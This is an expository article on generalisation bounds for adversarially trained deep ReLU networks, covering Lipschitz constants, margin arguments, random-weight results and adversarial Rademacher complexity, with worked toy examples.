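# Adversarial generalisation bounds for deep ReLU networks

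## Which gaps do these bounds concern?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, despite having labelled the original correctly. In the textbook example, a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but labels it a wombat after an attacker adds noise too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have known of this effect in deep networks since 2013. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) define an adversarial example x′ by three conditions: it lies within a distance δ of the original x, it has the same true class as x, and the classifier is right at x and wrong at x′.

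The usual defence is adversarial training, which fits the network to the worst altered version of each training input instead of the input itself. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarially trained networks from 2020 and 2021 correctly classify about 80% of attacked training images but only about 60% of attacked test images. A generalisation bound is a theorem that sets an upper limit on a gap of this kind. There is more than one such gap, and researchers use their names loosely.

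### Networks, balls and losses

A deep ReLU network takes a vector x of d numbers and passes it through l layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector. Every layer except the last then replaces negative coordinates by zero, which is the effect of the function max(0, t), the rectified linear unit or ReLU:

z₀ = x,  zⱼ = max(0, Wⱼzⱼ₋₁ + bⱼ) for j = 1, …, l − 1,  f(x) = W_l z_(l−1) + b_l.

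The number l is the depth, and the width h is the size of the largest layer. Conventions vary slightly between papers. Xiao and colleagues leave out the bias vectors. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counts only the layers with a ReLU, so a network that has depth l in another paper can have depth l − 1 in this one. With two classes, labelled −1 and +1, the output f(x) is a single number and its sign is the predicted class.

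The perturbation ball B(x) is the set of inputs within distance δ of x. The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance, while the ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change in any one coordinate, which makes the ball a cube. The choice of norm matters a lot in high dimension. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072 coordinates, and a common attack radius is δ = 8/255 ≈ 0.031 in the ℓ∞ norm, on a scale where each coordinate runs from 0 to 1. Changing every coordinate by δ moves the image by δ√d ≈ 1.74 in the ℓ2 norm. If the classifier adds up the coordinates with weights of +1 and −1, this barely visible change can shift its score by dδ ≈ 96.

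Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss for predicting f(x) when the label is y. Three averages of it carry the whole subject:

- clean risk: R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], over the population;
- adversarial risk: A(f) = E[max ℓ(f(x′), y) over x′ in B(x)], over the population;
- adversarial loss on the sample: Â(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ max ℓ(f(xᵢ′), yᵢ) over xᵢ′ in B(xᵢ), for n training examples.

Adversarial training aims to minimise Â(f) over networks f. The label stays fixed while x′ ranges over the ball, so A(f) omits Petersen and Zech's condition on the true class. If the ball around an image of a panda contains an image of a wombat, classifying that second image as "wombat" still counts as an error. The adversary also knows the label, whereas the adversary in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) has no access to it.

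The clean risk R(f) never exceeds the adversarial risk A(f), for any network f, loss or δ. The ball around x contains x, so the largest loss over the ball is at least the loss at x, and averaging over the population preserves this inequality.

Users of a classifier care about the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one. Its gradient is zero wherever it is defined, so gradient descent cannot reduce it. Training therefore uses a surrogate, a smoother function of the product yf(x), which is positive when the prediction is right. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − yf(x)), the logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−yf(x))), and the squared loss is (1 − yf(x))². The hinge and squared losses are always at least as large as the 0-1 loss, as is the logistic loss if its logarithm has base 2. An upper bound on the adversarial hinge risk therefore also bounds the adversarial error rate from above.

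A network can have nearly the lowest possible adversarial hinge risk and still have an adversarial error well above the lowest possible. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, gives a counterexample from earlier work. Both classes are equally likely and spread uniformly over the same ball of radius δ around the origin, and the function equals −1/k at the origin and 1/k everywhere else. The adversary can move any input to the origin or to a point away from it, so the worst hinge loss is 1 + 1/k for both labels. As k grows, this approaches 1, the lowest adversarial hinge risk that any function attains here. Yet the adversary succeeds on every input, so the adversarial error is 1, while a classifier that always answers +1 has an error of ½. Every convex surrogate of this type has this problem for some distributions. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*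 (2025) reaches a similar negative result for the sets of functions used in practice. Frank regards the bad distributions as atypical, which is fair, since it is unusual to classify two classes that coincide exactly, but unless such distributions are ruled out, a bound on excess hinge risk does not guarantee a bound on excess error.

### Three gaps on a line

In this example, the population consists of the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, each with probability 1/5. Input 1 has label −1 and the others have label +1. The adversary may move an input by up to δ = 0.6. The network has a single ReLU, f(x) = max(0, x) − 3.5, and predicts +1 when x ≥ 3.5.

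| Input | Label | f(x) | Clean error | Ball | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2.5 | no | 0.4 to 1.6 | no |
| 2 | +1 | −1.5 | yes | 1.4 to 2.6 | yes |
| 3 | +1 | −0.5 | yes | 2.4 to 3.6 | yes |
| 4 | +1 | 0.5 | no | 3.4 to 4.6 | yes |
| 5 | +1 | 1.5 | no | 4.4 to 5.6 | no |

The clean risk under the 0-1 loss is R(f) = 0.4 and the adversarial risk is A(f) = 0.6. Suppose the training sample consists of inputs 1 and 5. The network correctly classifies every point in the balls around these inputs, so Â(f) = 0.

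One more number is necessary, the lowest adversarial risk A* that any classifier attains. The balls around 1 and 2 overlap between 1.4 and 1.6, and their labels differ, so every classifier fails on at least one of the two. A threshold at 1.7 fails only on input 2. Hence A* = 0.2, although the lowest clean risk R* is 0 (put the threshold at 1.5). The three gaps are:

- adversarial-clean gap: A(f) − R(f) = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2;
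- robust generalisation gap: A(f) − Â(f) = 0.6 − 0 = 0.6;
- excess adversarial risk: A(f) − A* = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

The adversarial-clean gap compares a network's adversarial and clean risks on the same population, without reference to the training sample. For the 0-1 loss, it is the probability that the network classifies an input correctly but the input lies within δ of the decision boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) call this the boundary error in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. In the example, only input 4 meets this condition. The robust generalisation gap compares the network's risk on new data with its risk on training data under the same attack. The excess adversarial risk compares the network's adversarial risk with that of the best possible competitor, so it excludes unavoidable error from overlaps like the one between inputs 1 and 2.

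Xiao and colleagues use "robust generalization gap" for population minus training adversarial risk, as does *Does Order Matter* (2026). Shi and colleagues use the same phrase for the difference between adversarial and clean performance. On the toy problem, the first gap is 0.6 and the second is 0.2. When Shi and colleagues conclude that a robust generalisation gap is inevitable, they mean that adversarial performance stays worse than clean performance. Readers who know the phrase from Xiao and colleagues may mistake this for a claim about training and test data. Here the phrase always has Xiao and colleagues' meaning.

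"Excess adversarial risk" is also ambiguous, but less so. Frank's account includes a theorem that some classifier attains the lowest adversarial 0-1 risk, so A* is a sound benchmark. In *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023) instead subtract the lowest adversarial risk within a narrower set, made up of the networks under study and a class of smooth functions. Narrowing the set can reduce the excess but never increase it.

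The gap also depends on the loss. Under the hinge loss, the toy network has Â(f) = 0.05 and A(f) = 1.28, a robust generalisation gap of 1.23. Scaling up the weights to double all its outputs changes no predictions, but it lowers the adversarial hinge loss on the sample to 0 and raises the adversarial hinge risk to 1.92. This is one reason why so many of the bounds contain the size of the weights.

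### Splitting the excess

The excess adversarial risk is the hardest of the three to attack directly, because A* belongs to a classifier that nobody knows. Shi and colleagues avoid the difficulty with a short inequality:

A(f) − A* ≤ [A(f) − R(f)] + [R(f) − R*].

In words, the excess adversarial risk is at most the adversarial-clean gap plus the excess clean risk. For the proof, add and subtract R(f) and R*:

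A(f) − A* = [A(f) − R(f)] + [R(f) − R*] + [R* − A*].

We still need to show that the last bracket is not positive. Let g be a classifier with adversarial risk A*. Its clean risk R(g) satisfies R* ≤ R(g) ≤ A*, because no classifier has clean risk below R* and clean risk never exceeds adversarial risk. We can therefore drop the bracket. The argument doesn't rely on any property of networks or the 0-1 loss, and Shi and colleagues repeat it for the squared loss in regression.

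On the toy problem the right-hand side is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, while the true excess is 0.4. The difference of 0.2 is A* − R*, the gap between the lowest possible adversarial risk and the lowest possible clean risk. Zhang and colleagues give an example where this gap is large. They cut the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes of width δ with alternating labels. The classifier that follows the stripes has clean risk 0 and adversarial risk 1, because every input lies within δ of a stripe of the other class. A classifier that always answers +1 has clean and adversarial risk ½, which is the lowest possible adversarial risk. For the stripe-following classifier, the inequality therefore gives an upper bound of 1, while the true excess is ½. Now suppose instead that inputs from opposite classes are always at least 2δ apart and the adversary can move an input only to other possible inputs. Then no ball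 contains inputs of both classes, the adversary cannot raise the best clean classifier's risk, A* equals R*, and the inequality becomes an equality. Shi and colleagues assume a class separation of this size in their classification results.

The training sample is absent from all this. It enters by a second route, which Petersen and Zech set out for clean risk and which carries over to the adversarial case. Let f̂ minimise Â over a class F of networks, and let s be the largest difference between A and Â, in either direction, over the class. For any other network g in F,

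A(f̂) ≤ Â(f̂) + s ≤ Â(g) + s ≤ A(g) + 2s.

Taking g to be the best network in F shows that the excess adversarial risk of f̂ is at most 2s plus the amount by which g's adversarial risk exceeds A*. Liu and colleagues similarly split their excess risk into a generalisation error and an approximation error. A larger class reduces the approximation error and usually increases the generalisation error.

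### Bounds for every network, and networks that merely exist

The quantity s involves every network in the class, and it has to. For one network, fixed before anyone draws the data, Â(f) is an average of n independent losses with mean A(f), and the two are close with high probability. Training breaks this argument, because it picks the network after looking at the sample and favours networks that the sample flatters. The remedy is a bound that holds for all networks at once. Xiao and colleagues state the standard one, which Yin and colleagues published in 2019. For a loss between 0 and C, with probability at least 1 − τ over the draw of the sample, every f in the class satisfies

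A(f) ≤ Â(f) + 2·(adversarial Rademacher complexity) + 3C√(log(2/τ)/(2n)).

The complexity term measures how well the worst-case losses of the class can correlate with random signs on the sample. (Xiao and colleagues write δ for the failure probability, here τ, and ε for the perturbation radius.) The probability is only over the draw of the data. An unlucky draw is always possible. In the toy problem, two random draws both land on inputs 1 or 5 with probability 0.16, and the network then has zero adversarial loss on its sample even though its adversarial risk is 0.6. Outside the unlucky draws, the inequality holds for any network the training procedure returns.

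An existence result, unlike a uniform bound, only guarantees that some networks generalise well. Shi and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the data and on δ, infinitely many networks minimise the adversarial training loss and also have a small excess adversarial risk. They state that such proofs leave open how an optimisation algorithm could find these networks. In the toy sample of inputs 1 and 5, any threshold from 1.7 to 4.4 gives zero adversarial training loss. The threshold at 1.7 has adversarial risk 0.2, the lowest possible, so some network with zero training loss is optimal. The threshold at 3.5 also has zero training loss, but its adversarial risk is 0.6. A uniform bound must cover both thresholds, so for this sample it must allow a gap of at least 0.6.

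Covering every network is expensive, and the price is often a vacuous bound, one larger than the greatest value the bounded quantity can take. For the 0-1 loss that value is 1. The simplest uniform bound in Petersen and Zech's book shows how quickly this happens. For a finite class of N functions and a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − τ, the population and sample averages of every function differ by at most

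√((log N + log(2/τ))/(2n)).

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean, to each function and adds up the N failure probabilities. The same proof works for adversarial losses. With n = 50,000 and τ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.007 for a single network fixed in advance (N = 1). A network with p parameters, each stored in 32 bits, is one of at most 2^(32p) networks. For p = 1,000 and the same n and τ, the bound is 0.47, which is weak but still informative. The bound passes 1 at about 4,500 parameters and reaches 47 at ten million.

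Counting networks is the crudest method, and the weight-based bounds do better by using more than the number of parameters. However, *LORE* (2025), a paper on robust image encoders, derives complexity bounds for adversarial training and acknowledges that such bounds often dramatically overestimate the real gap. Proving non-vacuous bounds for networks as trained is a research aim in itself, as in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025). A vacuous bound may still correctly describe how a gap shrinks with more data. The counting bound halves whenever n quadruples, but for the network with ten million parameters it stays above 1 until the sample reaches roughly 110 million examples.

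## How does a Lipschitz constant bound the gap between adversarial and clean risk?

The simplest bound on the adversarial-clean gap needs no training sample. It needs only a limit on how fast the network's output can change. The Lipschitz constant of f, for a stated norm, is the smallest number C with

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ C‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

Suppose also that the loss is K-Lipschitz in the output, so that changing the prediction by some amount changes the loss by at most K times as much. The hinge and logistic losses have K = 1. The squared loss gets steeper without limit, so it has no finite K in general, but K = 2(1 + M) works if the outputs stay between −M and M. For any x′ in the perturbation ball around x,

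ℓ(f(x′), y) ≤ ℓ(f(x), y) + K|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ℓ(f(x), y) + KCδ.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on x′, so it also covers the worst point in the ball. Averaging over the population gives

A(f) − R(f) ≤ KCδ.

The toy network f(x) = max(0, x) − 3.5 has C = 1, so with the hinge loss and δ = 0.6 the bound is 0.6. Its clean hinge risk is 0.9 and its adversarial hinge risk is 1.28, a gap of 0.38. The gap is smaller than the bound because the hinge loss is flat over all or most of the perturbation at inputs 1 and 5, so the adversary raises the loss there by 0 and 0.1 respectively, instead of 0.6.

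This inequality holds with certainty for every network and every population. However, it gives no information about R(f) itself. For example, a network with constant output has C = 0 and no gap, but is useless.

### From losses to errors

The argument fails for the 0-1 loss, which jumps from 0 to 1 as the score crosses zero. An arbitrarily small change in the output can therefore change the loss by 1, so no finite K exists. A small C alone doesn't protect against errors. For example, multiplying the toy network's outputs by 0.001 reduces C to 0.001 but leaves the 0-1 gap at 0.2.

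What matters is C relative to the margin, which for a single output is yf(x). If the margin at x is positive, then for every x′

yf(x′) ≥ yf(x) − C‖x − x′‖,

and the right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖x − x′‖ < yf(x)/C. So no adversarial example lies closer to x than margin/C. Rescaling the network changes the margin and C by the same factor and leaves this distance alone. For the 0-1 loss it follows that

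A(f) − R(f) ≤ P(0 ≤ yf(x) ≤ Cδ),

the probability that the network is right by a margin of at most Cδ. In the toy problem Cδ = 0.6, and the only correct input with so small a margin is input 4, at 0.5. The bound is 0.2, which is exactly the gap.

With several classes, the network outputs a vector of scores, and an input perturbation of size at most δ moves that vector by at most Cδ. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, prove that the prediction cannot change if Cδ < margin/√2, with the ℓ2 norm for both inputs and scores. The √2 appears because the smallest change that produces a tie lowers the top score by half the margin and raises the runner-up by the other half, which moves the score vector by margin/√2.

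### Multiplying the layers

All of this presupposes a value for C. The usual way to get one is to bound each layer separately and multiply. If g has Lipschitz constant a and f has Lipschitz constant b, then applying g after f stretches a distance by at most b and then by at most a, so the composition has constant at most ab. (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey, give the proof for any ℓp norm.) A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so its constant is 1. A bias shifts both inputs equally and drops out. What remains is the operator norm ‖Wⱼ‖ of each weight matrix, the most by which it can stretch a vector:

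C ≤ ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·…·‖W_l‖.

Products like this one return in the bounds that depend on sample size. They are cheap to compute and can be badly wrong. Consider the absolute value, which a network with two ReLUs computes exactly:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has Lipschitz constant 1. In the network that computes it, the first weight matrix sends x to the pair (x, −x) and has ℓ2 operator norm √2. The second adds the pair and also has norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2. Applying the absolute value k times still gives |x|, with constant 1, but the product becomes 2^k. For k = 10, the product overstates the constant by a factor of 1,024.

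Both layers' norms are correct. The first layer stretches distances by √2, and the second stretches the distance between some pairs of vectors by √2. But the second layer attains its norm only when both coordinates grow together, and for any nonzero x one of the two ReLUs is off. Multiplying the norms assumes that each layer's worst case feeds the next layer's worst case, which need not happen.

### The norm of the attack

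A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its steepest slope determines C. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, start from the precise version of this fact. Against ℓ2 attacks, C is the largest ℓ2 norm that the gradient takes anywhere. Against ℓ∞ attacks, it is the largest ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates, because the adversary can push every coordinate at once. Write C₂ and C_∞ for the two constants. For any vector of d numbers, the ℓ1 norm lies between the ℓ2 norm and √d times the ℓ2 norm, so

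C₂ ≤ C_∞ ≤ √d·C₂.

The ratio C_∞/C₂ can reach both of its extremes, 1 and √d. A score that depends on a single pixel has C₂ = C_∞, while a score that adds up all the pixels with weights +1 and −1 has C₂ = √d and C_∞ = d. For this second score, with the image size and radius used earlier, an ℓ∞ adversary can cause a shift of 96, but an ℓ2 adversary can cause a shift of only 1.7. A constant computed for one norm therefore determines the other only to within a factor of √d.

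### Exact and local constants

Computing C exactly would avoid the looseness of the product, but Dirksen and colleagues cite two proofs that this is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the size of the network. The difficulty arises because the gradient depends on which ReLUs are on, and the number of possible on-off patterns is enormous. Dirksen and colleagues quote an upper bound from their earlier work of (eh/(d + 1))^((l−1)(d+1)) patterns, where e ≈ 2.718. For d = 784 and a single hidden layer of 1,024 units, that is about 10^431. According to Avant and Morgansen, the exact method available as of 2021 could handle only very small networks.

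A more practical remedy is to stop asking about all inputs. The global constant covers every pair of inputs, but an adversary who starts from x can only reach the ball around x. The local constant C(x) is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input between x and the points of that ball. The opening argument works just as well with C(x), and gives

A(f) − R(f) ≤ Kδ·E[C(x)],

an average over inputs where the global version has a maximum. For the absolute value at x = 3 with δ = 1, the unit max(0, −x) is zero throughout the ball. Delete it and the product drops from 2 to the correct value of 1.

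Avant and Morgansen turned this idea into an algorithm that goes through the network layer by layer, tracks how far a perturbation can have spread, and leaves out the ReLUs that must stay off. They compared the resulting certified radii, within which no adversarial example can exist, on one image per network. For a seven-layer digit classifier, the radius rose from 0.00051 with the global product to 0.052 with the local bound. For an eight-layer classifier of small colour photographs, it rose from 0.00039 to 0.0042. The closest adversarial example their attacks found for the second network was at distance 2.6, about 600 times the larger certified radius. The attacks may have missed closer examples, but it would be surprising if that explained the whole gap.

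A rival method bounds the constant by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. In 2021 it ran out of memory on any network larger than the digit classifier. Other researchers have since improved it, and Dirksen and colleagues mention an extension to ℓ∞ attacks and a more scalable successor.

### Networks with random weights

Mathematicians can determine C almost exactly, without computing it, for networks with random weights, which is how training begins. The results below concern networks with one output and l − 1 hidden layers of equal width h. The hidden weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/h, which preserves the squared length of a signal on average from layer to layer. The last layer's weights have variance 1.

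Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, proved that with one hidden layer, C₂ is of order √d with high probability. This holds with almost no conditions on the width or the biases. For deeper networks, their lower bound is √d/4 and their upper bound is a constant times

(3√2)^(l−1)·√(ln(eh/(d + 1)))·√d.

The upper bound requires h > d + 2, while the lower bound requires a width of at least a constant times d(l − 1)² and biases drawn from symmetric distributions. With ten hidden layers, the factor (3√2)^10 is about 1.9 million, so the 2023 result did not settle whether depth makes random networks much more fragile.

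The 2025 paper by Dirksen and colleagues, which shares authors with the earlier one, shows that it doesn't. For networks without biases, if the width is at least a constant times d(l − 1)⁶·ln(e(l − 1)), then with high probability, and up to constant factors,

C₂ ≈ √d·√(ln(e(l − 1))) and C_∞ ≈ d·√(ln(e(l − 1))).

Going from one hidden layer to ten multiplies the depth factor by only 1.8. The two constants differ by a factor of √d, the largest ratio possible, because the gradient of a random network spreads over all the coordinates. The proof of the upper bound limits how much the gradient can vary between two nearby inputs by controlling how many ReLUs can switch. The lower bounds still hold unchanged for networks with biases, since adding biases can't lower a network's constant. The upper bounds then require symmetric bias distributions with bounded density. For well-behaved distributions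 of this kind, the factor √(ln(e(l − 1))) becomes roughly √l + √(ln h).

These theorems also show how much the product of norms can overestimate the Lipschitz constant. A random h × h matrix with entries of variance 2/h has an operator norm of about 2√2 ≈ 2.8 when h is large, and a network with ten hidden layers has nine such matrices. The first matrix contributes at least a further factor of √2 and the last about √h, so the product exceeds 16,000·√d, although the true constant is of order √d. The product is too large because the signal almost never points in the direction that a layer stretches by 2.8, and because about half the ReLUs are off.

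A random network without biases typically has a score at x about as large as ‖x‖₂, which for an image is a sizeable fraction of √d. Dividing this score by C gives a distance within which x has no adversarial examples. This distance is of order 1 in the ℓ2 norm, but only of order 1/√d in the ℓ∞ norm. For d = 3,072, 1/√d is 0.018, comparable to the usual ℓ∞ attack radius of 0.031.

The width condition is extreme, requiring at least ten billion units per layer for d = 3,072 and ten hidden layers. The theorems also describe networks only before training changes their weights, so they do not cover deployed classifiers. Dirksen and colleagues leave trained ReLU networks to future work.

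### A curve instead of a line

Apart from changes in C(x), every bound so far grows in proportion to δ, but many losses level off as δ increases. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) replaces the straight line KCδ with a concave curve, whose slope never increases.

Let G(t) be the largest increase in loss that an adversary can cause at any training example by moving the input by at most t. Let Ĝ be the lowest concave curve that lies on or above G. Chu proves that an adversary that moves the training inputs by δ on average can raise the average training loss by at most Ĝ(δ). This adversary is stronger than the ordinary one, which must keep each input within a perturbation ball of radius δ, because it can concentrate the movement on a few vulnerable inputs or on a fraction of the probability of one input. The bound therefore holds for the ordinary adversary too.

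Moving an input by distance t raises its loss by at most G(t), and hence by at most Ĝ(t). The average increase over all the inputs the adversary moves is therefore at most the average of Ĝ(t). Because Ĝ is concave, Jensen's inequality bounds this average by the value of Ĝ at the average distance. That distance is at most δ, so the gap between adversarial and clean risk is at most Ĝ(δ). If the loss and network together are Lipschitz with constant KC, then G(t) ≤ KCt. Since KCt is concave in t, Ĝ(t) ≤ KCt as well, and the old bound is a special case.

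Unlike the old bound, the curve works for the 0-1 loss. Take the toy network, which switches class at 3.5, and the training inputs 1 and 5, which lie 2.5 and 1.5 from the switch. So G jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 1.5, and Ĝ(t) is t/1.5 up to that point and 1 afterwards. At δ = 0.6, the bound is 0.4. The stronger adversary can get as close to this as it likes by moving 80% of the probability at input 5 just past the switch, an average distance of 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.6. The bound is loose for the perturbation-ball adversary, which cannot raise the risk at all because neither ball reaches 3.5.

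For a deep network, computing G is usually intractable, as Chu acknowledges, so the paper builds a looser curve layer by layer. This curve can still be tighter than the Lipschitz line when layers saturate. The sigmoid, for example, is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1 and Lipschitz constant ¼. In the ℓ∞ norm, moving the input of a sigmoid layer by t moves its output by at most tanh(t/4), which is below 1 for every t, while the Lipschitz line passes 1 at t = 4 and reaches 5 at t = 20. Chu also tested a small network with the similarly shaped tanh function on travel times in Madrid, and the curve was clearly tighter than the line.

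For ReLU layers and linear layers, however, Chu's layerwise curve is the Lipschitz line. Composing these lines gives another line, so the bound for a deep ReLU network is still the product of operator norms times δ. The exact curve for the whole network can be lower. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) never rises by more than 1 when x moves by a distance t, however large t is, whereas the product bound is 2t. But finding the exact curve requires analysing the whole network at once, which is the original hard problem.

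Chu's second result concerns adversarial Rademacher complexity, the random-sign term in the uniform bound. The worst-case loss at an example equals its clean loss plus its growth, the amount that the adversary can add. The best match of a sum with random signs is at most the sum of the best matches. So the adversarial complexity exceeds the clean complexity by at most the complexity of the growth terms. These are never negative, so their correlation with any signs is at most their average. For a class of ReLU networks, this gives

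extra complexity ≤ Kδ × (the largest product of operator norms in the class).

This bound doesn't depend on width, input dimension or the spread of the data, unlike the earlier bounds that Chu cites. Chu also claims that it doesn't depend on depth, but that is too strong, because the product has one factor per layer. Ten layers of norm 2, for example, give 1,024. The bound also has no factor of 1/√n. Linear models do have this factor because the adversary adds the same amount at every input, so the random signs largely cancel.

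Without that factor, the theorem adds little to the basic inequality. Inserting the theorem into the uniform bound, which contains twice the complexity, produces a term of 2KCδ. Bounding A(f) by R(f) + KCδ first and then applying an ordinary generalisation bound to the clean risk is better, because the term is then only KCδ. More data doesn't reduce the term in either case.

Chu also applies the curve to generalisation, replacing δ with the distance between the sample and the population. In high dimension, that distance shrinks like n^(−1/d). For d = 784, halving it takes 2^784 (about 10^236) times as many examples.

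The accompanying experiment used 1,000 training images of handwritten digits from MNIST. The base network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, a width of 1,024 and an input dimension of d = 784. Chu trained it against a one-step gradient attack in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms at a range of radii, with ten runs per radius, and recorded the difference between training and test accuracy. Separate series varied the depth (2, 4 and 6), the width, and the input dimension (196, 784 and 3,136). The difference did not grow sharply with depth or width. It was larger at d = 196 than at d = 3,136, and it was concave in δ in many of the plots.

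This is evidence against bounds that grow steeply with the size of the network. It is weaker evidence for Chu's bound, because the paper reports neither the bound's value for these networks nor the product of norms that determines it. A one-step attack also underestimates the worst case. The result on input dimension may have a simpler cause, at least for ℓ2 attacks. Shrinking an image to a quarter of its pixels roughly halves its ℓ2 norm, so an attack of the same radius is stronger relative to the image.

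### Does a small constant cost accuracy?

All these bounds reward a small C, and the natural worry is that a network which can't change quickly can't separate the classes. It can, if the classes are far enough apart. Let s be the class separation, and let P and N be the sets of positive and negative inputs. Define

f(x) = [dist(x, N) − dist(x, P)]/s.

Moving x by some distance changes each of the two terms by at most that distance, so C is at most 2/s. On a positive input, the second term is zero and the first is at least s, so f(x) ≥ 1. Likewise, f(x) ≤ −1 on negative inputs. So f makes no errors, and its margin divided by C is at least s/2, which means no attack with a radius below s/2 succeeds. No classifier can guarantee a larger radius, because the midpoint between two inputs with opposite labels at distance s is s/2 from both, and its label must be wrong for one of them.

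The worry is justified for the way people train, because minimising the clean hinge risk under a cap on C can select a classifier that makes errors even when the cap allows one that makes none. In the toy population s = 1, so margins of 1 on both sides require C = 2. Suppose we cap C at 0.5. The function 0.5x − 0.75 satisfies the cap and classifies all five inputs correctly, with a hinge risk of 0.35. But the lowest hinge risk possible under the cap is 0.3, and every function that attains it, including 0.5x, gets input 1 wrong.

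If opposite classes come closer together than 2δ, as with the narrow stripes of Zhang and colleagues, some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, but the data and the attack radius cause it. A separate objection is that, by the law of robustness, a network that fits its training data exactly must have a large C unless it is heavily over-parameterised. Geuchen and colleagues point out that this lower bound on C does not apply when the fit is imperfect.

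## How does the bound shrink as the sample grows?

The Lipschitz bound KCδ limits the difference between two population risks, so it doesn't change with the sample size. But the robust generalisation gap A(f) − Â(f) depends on the sample. The usual tool for bounding it is Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of networks can fit noise.

### Matching random signs

Take a class F of networks and n training examples. Toss a fair coin for each example and let σᵢ be +1 or −1 accordingly. Then find the network in F whose losses best match the signs, high where σᵢ = +1 and low where σᵢ = −1. The Rademacher complexity is the score of the best match, averaged over the coin tosses:

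Rad(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) ].

The adversarial version puts the worst loss in each perturbation ball in place of the ordinary loss:

Rad_δ(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ · (max ℓ(f(x′), yᵢ) over x′ in B(xᵢ)) ].

For the toy sample of inputs 1 and 5 with δ = 0.6, let F contain every classifier that answers +1 from some threshold upwards. Under the 0-1 loss, thresholds up to 1.6 fail on input 1, thresholds above 4.4 fail on input 5, and those in between fail on neither. The possible pairs of losses are therefore (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). For the signs (+, +), (+, −), (−, +) and (−, −), the largest signed sums of losses are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their average is ¾, and dividing by n = 2 gives Rad_δ(F) = 0.375. With losses between 0 and 1, the complexity cannot exceed ½, because each plus sign adds at most 1, each minus sign adds at most 0, and on average half the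 signs are plus.

Rad_δ(F) is the complexity term in the uniform bound given earlier. For losses between 0 and 1, that bound is

A(f) ≤ Â(f) + 2·Rad_δ(F) + 3√(log(2/τ)/(2n)),

with probability at least 1 − τ, for every f in F.

The proof uses a hypothetical second sample of n examples. A(f) is the expected adversarial loss on that sample, so the largest gap over F is on average no more than the largest difference between the two samples' losses. Because both samples come from the same population, swapping their i-th examples doesn't change this average, and we can attach a random sign to each pair. Separating the pairs leaves two copies of the complexity, which gives the factor 2. The last term covers unlucky samples, and it is small because changing one example moves the largest gap by at most 1/n. With n = 50,000 and τ = 0.01, this term is 0.022.

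Worst-case losses can replace ordinary ones here because the proof requires only that losses lie between 0 and 1. The hard part is determining how large Rad_δ(F) is. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, also cite a converse showing that, up to constants and lower-order terms, the complexity is a lower bound on the largest gap in the class. A particular trained network may still have a much smaller gap.

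### Linear classifiers

Yin and colleagues worked out the complexity for linear classifiers f(x) = w·x, as did Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, independently. Here the adversary's best move has a formula. The lowest value of y(w·x′) over the ball is

y(w·x) − δ‖w‖*,

where ‖w‖* is the ℓ2 norm of w for ℓ2 attacks and the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ attacks. Every example loses the same amount, whatever its input or label. In the sum with random signs, this amount multiplies Σᵢσᵢ, which is typically of size √n, not n. If m is the largest ‖w‖* in the class, then

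complexity of worst margins ≤ complexity of clean margins + δm/(2√n).

A loss with K = 1 cannot increase the complexity of the margins, by a standard lemma, so the right-hand side also bounds Rad_δ(F).

The bound depends on the input dimension d through m. If the class limits the ℓ2 norm of w to W, then m = W for ℓ2 attacks but √d·W for ℓ∞ attacks. If it limits the ℓ1 norm to W, then m = W for both. Yin and colleagues proved a lower bound that matches up to a constant, so under an ℓ2 limit the √d is unavoidable for ℓ∞ attacks. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended both bounds to every pair of norms. For an ℓ_a attack and a limit on the ℓ_b norm of the weights, the dimension-dependent factor is max{1, d^(1−1/a−1/b)}. They recommend choosing the penalty on the weights so that this factor is 1, which for ℓ∞ attacks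 means an ℓ1 penalty.

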